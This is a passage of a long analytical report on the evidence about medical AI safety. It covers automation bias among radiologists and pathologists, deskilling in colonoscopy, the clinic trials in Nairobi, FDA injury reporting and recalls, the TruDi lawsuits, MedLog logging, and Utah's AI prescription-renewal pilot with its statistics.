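| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit. If the same pattern holds in radiology, the very experienced radiologists also had little to gain from a correct suggestion.

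Other studies found much less harm. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The AI's advice also helped little, leading the pathologists to correct a mistake in only 29 assessments.

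In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists did worse after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6 percent), mainly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. By the study's strict definition, pathologists adopted the AI's error in 12 of those 120 observations, or one in ten. That rate is still far lower than it was for the radiologists who were shown made-up suggestions.

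The trials with planted errors exaggerate the harm an accurate system would do in a normal week, since no hospital would buy software that was wrong in 30 to 50 percent of cases. They are more informative about what happens to a patient whose case the AI gets wrong. Physicians may also trust a system that is right 98 percent of the time more than radiologists trusted one that had read ten mammograms correctly, which would make its rare errors harder to catch.

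### Whether physicians lose the skill

A reviewer can only catch an AI's error if they could have done the task themselves. The best-known evidence that this ability fades comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) measured how often physicians found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced an AI that points out such growths on the screen, physicians found at least one in 28.4 percent of examinations. Some months later, physicians at the same centres found at least one in 22.4 percent of examinations done with the AI switched off.

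A loss of that size within months would be alarming in experienced physicians, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things had changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in a similar period afterwards, so the physicians may have been more rushed or tired. The later patients may also have had fewer growths to find. That would help explain why, even with the AI switched on, physicians found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of the later examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If only their skill had changed, the AI ought to have made up for more of the loss.

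The physicians may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the AI to point something out, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A better study would follow the same physicians for longer, randomly assign some to work without AI, and test whether detection recovers with practice. Until then, the Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring how physicians perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

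### Two studies in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI advice in everyday care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green light if no action is needed, yellow if it has advice, and red if the clinician should review the decision.

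In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Based on physicians' reviews of the records, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the language model. The tool also led clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same decision look better to a reviewer.

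*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

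The raw and adjusted figures favour different groups because patients with and without the tool were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. A clinic with sicker patients could easily distort the raw totals. Within 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimates favoured the tool. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and that proving a difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with AI, so there is much stronger evidence that the tool improves records than that it improves patients' health.

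The trial also shows that review can fail when clinicians ignore good advice, as well as through automation bias. A panel of experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases. Some clinicians may have had reasons that were not in the record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. Even so, they seem to have ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

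### Which kinds of review help

There is little evidence that asking physicians to **decide before they see the AI's answer** is an effective safeguard. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order did not significantly affect the overall score, and physicians who used the AI from the start did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physicians in the CORA study all answered first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

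The order in which the physician and the AI answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. Even so, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician's answer was in the prompt, compared with 3 percent when it was not. This means the model's second opinion is not very independent if it is given the physician's answer first. Having physicians decide first is therefore most useful if the hospital keeps their answers from the model until both are final. It also gives physicians regular practice at working without AI and leaves a record of when the two disagreed.

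**Showing the evidence** helps on average. CORA was right 93 percent of the time when physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 66 percent of the time when they found none. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support. However, *AI Consilium* cites a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy. Physicians can check an answer against its source, but they still have to notice when the source is about a different kind of patient.

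Reviewing only flagged cases looks the most promising, mainly because it limits the damage a reviewer can do. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A physician who reviews them all, and performs about as well as those in the CORA study, corrects about 17 errors but changes about 95 right answers to wrong ones. If a separate check instead flags 40 of the 50 errors along with 95 right answers, the physician reviews only 135 cases and can spend seven times as long on each. At the same rates, the physician would correct about 13 errors and spoil about 10 right answers. If the extra time raised the correction rate to two-thirds, the physician would correct about 27 errors and still spoil about 10 right answers.

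The figures for the flag are invented, and the result depends on how accurate the flag is. A randomised trial tested a similar flag with 72 physicians with training in AI. Half of the ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they saw contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is on medical tests, and a coloured light for each case based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both pieces of information together, so the light may not account for the whole difference. Other language models may also be better at spotting errors planted by a researcher than errors they would have made themselves.

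The Nairobi trial also shows that a flag achieves little if clinicians override it without good reason, so a hospital could require them to write down why they disagree. The hospital would also need someone to check a random sample of unflagged cases, because the flag in the example misses ten errors that no physician would otherwise see.

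## What injury reports and recalls show about medical AI

Nobody has counted the patients harmed by AI in American hospitals. The closest thing to a count is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least 115 of them mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

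Such small numbers could mean that the devices are very safe or that few of their errors get reported. There are good reasons to suspect underreporting for AI that helps with diagnosis.

### How an injury reaches the FDA

Manufacturers file more than 95 percent of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. For certain high-risk events the deadline is five working days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Physicians' offices don't have to report anything, though any clinician or patient may.

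The form has spaces for the patient's age and sex, the outcome, a description of the event, and the device's name, maker, model and serial number. Standard terms describe what went wrong. This suits a pump that stops or an implant that breaks. In data for May to September 2026 from openFDA, the agency's data service, the most common term was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", used 161,618 times. "Computer Software Problem" was used 9,388 times. None of the 40 most common terms mentions AI or a missed diagnosis. To find AI cases, Reuters had to look for reports about products on the FDA's list of AI devices.

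### Why a missed diagnosis seldom counts as a device fault

Suppose a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays overlooks a small one. The radiologist misses it too, and another hospital finds the cancer 14 months later. To report the program's error, somebody would have to go back to the old X-ray, see that the tumour was visible, and learn that software had examined the image. They would also need a record of what the software had marked, which the hospital may not have kept. Even then, most people would attribute the error to the radiologist, and the manufacturer might never hear about it.

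The program may also have performed as its maker promised. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, it will miss 100 of every 1,000 tumours, so a single miss does not show that it is faulty. If its sensitivity dropped to 80 percent at one hospital, it would miss 200 of every 1,000, but nobody would notice without counting the missed tumours.

Medtronic's implantable heart monitors use AI to sort real alerts from false ones. According to at least 16 reports, the monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other incidents on how data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. The company warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify abnormal rhythms. Heart monitors store tracings that someone can examine later, so errors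 should be easier to establish than in the X-ray example.

### Late, incomplete and missing reports

A manufacturer that knows about an injury may still report it late. Researchers writing in *The BMJ* examined about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive reports that 71 percent arrived on time, 9.1 percent took more than 180 days, and 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

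*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that a later study found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers linked the undercount to the FDA's acceptance of incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The public record used to have much larger gaps. In 2017 alone, manufacturers reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions through a summary programme that the public could not see, as KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed. The FDA ended most of the exemptions that allowed this reporting that year.

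These figures cover all devices, and they leave out every error that nobody recognised. ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, surveyed 124 safety and quality leaders. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, and some of the errors may have come from software that is not a medical device. Still, 11 such accounts from 124 people in one year suggest that 115 reports from the whole country in nearly five years is a serious undercount. ECRI has since opened its own reporting network to AI errors, including near misses.

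### Recalls of AI devices

ECRI (2026) reported in December that the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices. In the most detailed study of recalls, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 devices on the FDA's November 2024 list to the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3 percent of those listed. A recall can be a software correction or a removal from the market, and it does not mean that anyone was hurt.

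| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Function delayed or lost | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The count of 182 overstates the number of separate faults, because one recall that covers five devices counts five times. The causes can also lie in any part of the product, not only its algorithm. An AI-enabled scanner recalled for a loose part would appear in these figures even if its algorithm worked correctly, and a biochemical hazard probably did not come from an algorithm.

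Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of the FDA's clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Some of this difference may reflect how new AI devices are. A product cleared in January 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study, while the comparison figure comes from research on devices from 2008 to 2017. Only about 3.4 percent of the AI devices were recalled within a year of clearance, and about 8.2 percent within five years. Manufacturers had not resolved 108 of the recalls when the study ended, including 20 that were more than three years old.

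Nearly all of the devices came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually requires no new test on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. Validation probably catches some faults before sale, though companies that pay for it may also be more careful in other ways.

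Recalls were even more strongly linked to company type. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possible reason is that large companies have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to handle a recall. A small firm may have no recalls because its product is good, or because too few hospitals use the product for its faults to be noticed.

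The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. However, the researchers used public data and described their method, so others can check them.

The FDA may now be less able to find faults before a device goes on sale. Former and current staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some device reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled since. A department spokesperson said the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

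### The TruDi sinus navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to it. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

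| | About three years before AI | About four years after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | 8 | at least 100 |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | at least 10 |
| Reports per year | about 3 | about 25 |

In most of the reported injuries after 2021, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

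Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, says TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, and surgeons later removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had surgery in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology and added it despite a warning from the surgeon, a paid consultant to the company. Reuters could not verify these claims, and both cases were still under way in February 2026.

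Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi during operations in which something went wrong. Integra says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

Integra is right that the reports cannot prove cause. They don't show how many operations took place. Reports per year rose about ninefold, but if surgeons also used TruDi in nine times as many operations, the rate per operation did not change. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and a lawsuit can prompt people to report incidents they otherwise wouldn't have. It is also unclear which part of the system, if any, was at fault. A surgeon who sees an instrument displayed in the wrong place on the screen can't tell whether the tracking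 equipment or the machine learning caused the error. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, which makes the software's effect even harder to isolate.

None of this shows that the AI is safe. A ninefold rise would justify an investigation that collects the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and recordings of the positions shown on the screen. If the rate per operation rose sharply with the new version, Integra's argument would be much weaker.

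### Software that escapes FDA review

Some software that influences treatment cannot appear in recall studies because the law does not treat it as a medical device. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in 2016. To be exempt, software must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for them rather than rely mainly on the software.

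The exemption could cover a program that reads the record of the woman recovering from bowel surgery, lists suitable antibiotics and shows her physician the guideline behind each one. It would not cover a program that looks for pneumonia on her chest X-ray or an app that advises her directly.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to stay exempt from the device rules. The agency relaxed this requirement in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the rules against software that makes a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

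This relies more on the physician's ability to review the reasons, which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the study of the skin-disease assistant CORA, physicians who started with the right answer usually abandoned it when a cited source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one.

Manufacturers also have no legal duty to report injuries involving exempt software. Researchers had to use patient records, not MAUDE, to find out how many sepsis cases Epic's model missed.

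### Generative AI and ECRI's list of hazards

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The previous month, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper sorts them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a blood test would rank low on both scales, and an agent that changes a drug dose by itself would rank high.

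The FDA is considering testing generative AI devices much as medical schools and hospitals assess physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. The second stage could mean running the device on real cases without letting its output affect care, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. Regulators will also have to deal with devices built on another company's language model, which that company may update after the device goes on sale.

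The FDA's discussion paper has 26 questions for the public and proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA received hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but opposes extending them to software outside the legal definition of a device. That limit would leave the exemption for decision support unchanged.

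The AMA has called for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk. In June, its members also voted to seek regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, and standards for validating AI decision support and showing the evidence behind its advice. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the audits would be annual and could also follow a significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. An audit after each major update would address one of the FDA's hardest problems, which is that tests of one version of a model may reveal little about later versions.

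In April the association had asked Congress to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness and to require continuing safety checks on all health chatbots, according to TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots*.

Chatbots also top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI tested general products that patients and clinicians use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out those designed for health care, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI ranks hazards by how urgent it considers them, not by how many people they have injured. On its separate list of patient safety concerns, ECRI puts AI in diagnosis first and the failure to recognise and report harm fifth. The two problems are connected because a physician who follows a chatbot's bad advice may leave no record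 that a chatbot was involved.

### Logging every use

A hospital could learn much more by recording every use of its AI, including when nothing seems to go wrong. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for this called MedLog. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and the user's feedback. The outcome can be added days later. In the X-ray example, the log would show what the software had marked, and the hospital could count the cancers the software missed after linking later diagnoses to the records.

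The team tried MedLog in the intensive care unit of Bern's university hospital, where a model called BEACON warns of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In logs from 212 admissions, 16.5 percent of all alarms did come in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about the same rate of alarms in that hour as those who stayed stable, so the alarms were little help in deciding whom to watch, and they came when physicians were already busy with new patients. The unit stopped sending physicians BEACON alerts during the first hour after admission. Showing that this is safe would require comparing patients admitted before and after the change.

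The logs also showed a more dangerous fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A physician might take a falling score as a sign of recovery when it had fallen because nobody had tested the patient's blood for a day. BEACON's developers had checked for this kind of bias before the model went into use and found only a minor effect, partly because they had excluded time points with missing measurements.

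An injury report probably would not have revealed this pattern, because each low score looks reasonable by itself. A related weakness of the Epic sepsis model was that it relied on clinicians having already suspected an infection.

A log can also record near misses. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from a wearable sensor to warn that tetanus was getting worse. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of the disease reaching its most severe stage. Their doubts were understandable, because they also received 20 false alerts about the same patient.

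The outcome is the hardest field to fill in because the result of a decision may come months later or at another hospital. Noori and colleagues accept that many records will be incomplete. Even a complete record may not show what caused the outcome. For instance, Bern's clinicians ordered more lactate tests after a BEACON alarm, but they might have noticed the patient getting worse without it. Hospitals also have to protect the data, and some may hesitate to keep such detailed records of errors that patients could sue over.

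Many hospitals would need help to analyse the logs. In late 2024 Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said he did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has hired ECRI to collect 12 months of performance data on AI devices from hospitals across the country, test some of the devices itself and publish the results. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

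## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

Injury reports arrive only after a device is in use. Utah is trying to gather evidence earlier. It lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe while physicians check the results, and reduces the checks if the results are good. The first company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription.

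### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah law allows only licensed people to prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set such rules aside for one named company through a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. The agency that regulates the profession, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement's first term can last no more than 12 months, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

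Doctronic signed its contract with the state in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. In the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription under the agreed plan. It makes a similar promise to any physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Harmed patients can still sue.

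The office says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for those physicians have not changed. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the contract. In the later phases, the named physician may never have seen the case, and the division has promised not to discipline them for that. An engineer who sealed drawings without seeing them could lose the right to practise.

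Who would pay for a mistake is also unsettled. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a doctor who signs a prescription would be. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

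### The argument from shortage

Doctronic told the state that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient whose prescription has run out may therefore wait weeks for an appointment and stop taking the drug in the meantime. Medical Economics (2026) cites a survey in which new patients in large American cities waited an average of about 26 days. The state's memorandum cites estimates that link about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians.

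The state makes a similar case for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

This argument is strongest for people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate in the memorandum. If an AI can't renew their prescriptions, they may have to go without the drug. The office also points out that in ordinary renewals, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests and seldom look closely at recent test results.

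The figure of 125,000 deaths is much less useful. It includes people who forget their pills, cannot afford them or stop because of side effects, and faster renewals would help few of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but he includes being unable to afford the medicine. Utah pharmacists can already give many patients an emergency refill without a physician's approval, typically for 30 days, so some patients waiting for an appointment can still get their medicine.

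A patient who would otherwise have asked their own doctor gains convenience but loses a review by someone who may know their history. As long as a physician has to approve every renewal, the pilot cannot save much of physicians' time, so the argument that it would ease a doctor shortage applies mainly to the later phases.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The memorandum says it also left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum names kidney tests as relevant. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache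 pills.

For example, a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

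A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist could take the patient's blood pressure, but the software cannot. The software may also lack recent test results, because Surescripts records what pharmacies dispensed, not what physicians found. The office considered requiring access to each patient's medical record, but it recommended a softer rule under which Doctronic must ask patients to share their record or accept a free video visit, and patients may refuse both. A strict rule would have shut out some of the people without a doctor, who have the most to gain but about whom the software is likely to have the least information.

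### How far the pilot has got

Doctronic originally planned to give its AI autonomy in stages. Physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it had gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The office later changed the first step so that each group of drugs now moves to the next step separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last class moves on. This is an improvement, because physicians would learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals that were mostly for cholesterol pills.

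Reports differ on whether the AI has renewed prescriptions without a physician's approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement" in January, and Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* said they took place without human oversight. But in April, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The pilot was still in that phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state's account is more reliable, and the early news stories seem to have described what the agreement would eventually allow. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it needed a new decision from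 the office to continue after that.

### Results from the first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The table applies its percentages to 1,000 requests.

| AI's recommendation | Physician's verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Send to a physician (28%) | Agreed (69%) | 193 |
| Send to a physician | Thought this overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

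The 65 disagreements over renewals were requests for more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal could go ahead without the extra information. The state counts a case as agreement if either physician approved, which gives a rate of 97 percent.

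That figure is too high, and 91 percent is the better one, because getting a second opinion only on the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also read the 655 approved cases and questioned 9 percent of them, as the first physician did, about 59 more would have been in doubt.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

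Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. This would help some of the 87 patients who did not need a physician. But the system could then also approve some of the 193 who did, so the state would need to see both numbers after any change.

### Why agreement with physicians is not safety

Suppose a patient's kidneys have weakened since a doctor last prescribed metformin, but the patient doesn't mention it and the pharmacy database doesn't include it. The AI recommends a renewal. The reviewing physician reads the information the AI collected, sees nothing wrong and approves. The pilot records that the AI and the physician agreed, but the patient may now be taking an unsafe dose. Similarly, the storage-room beam passed its check because the checker had received the wrong load figure.

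A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation may also accept it too readily, as physicians did in the experiments with planted errors.

Software can also have a high agreement rate without catching any dangerous requests. If 960 of every 1,000 prescriptions should be renewed, software that approves every request will agree with a perfect physician 96 percent of the time while missing all 40 dangerous cases. Doctronic's software does not approve everything, since it sent 28 percent of requests to a physician. But the example shows why the state should report the two kinds of recommendation separately, as it did in May.

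By the state's figures, when a physician disputed the AI's decision on a renewal, a second physician sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. Physicians often disagree with each other, so a disagreement with the AI does not prove that its decision was dangerous.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told Utah's medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. A better test would have some physicians decide from the full medical record without seeing the AI's answer. Researchers would then follow the patients for several months, because harm from a missed blood test may take that long to appear.

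### How many harmless cases are enough

Even perfect results in a few hundred cases leave room for a lot of harm. If each renewal has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of *n* harmless renewals in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* that rate is close to 3/n.

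| Harmless cases in a row | Serious harm could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the system renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 1.2 percent would mean 1,200 patients seriously harmed, compared with 10 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A single harmful case would raise the number needed for the last row from 30,000 to about 47,000. A pilot of this size could not confirm Oskowitz's claim to Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

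The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and similar, and that somebody would notice any harm. But renewals vary. If only 10 of the 250 prescriptions in a group are for a particular drug, a clean record still allows a rate of about 26 percent for that drug. (With so few cases, 3/n is slightly too high.) If the company changes the software after the first phase, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the new version.

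A physician must approve every renewal in the first phase, so a lack of injuries shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. To learn what would have happened without the physician, the state has to look at the renewals that physicians stopped and work out which would have hurt somebody.

It would be unfair to require 30,000 harmless cases from the AI and no evidence of safety from the clinicians it might replace. For this pilot, nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians' renewals cause harm. The state could compare the AI with clinicians on mistakes that are more common than serious injury, such as renewing a drug when a blood test is overdue. A few hundred cases might be enough to reveal a large difference.

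### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

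The state refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the pilot was operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill decision.

That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it does not answer the board's main worry, about renewals without a physician. The board described renewals as they should be, but if the office is right about clinicians working through queues, many patients don't get that reassessment now. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made the more careful claim that renewals often need individual judgement, for example about whether a patient's condition has changed.

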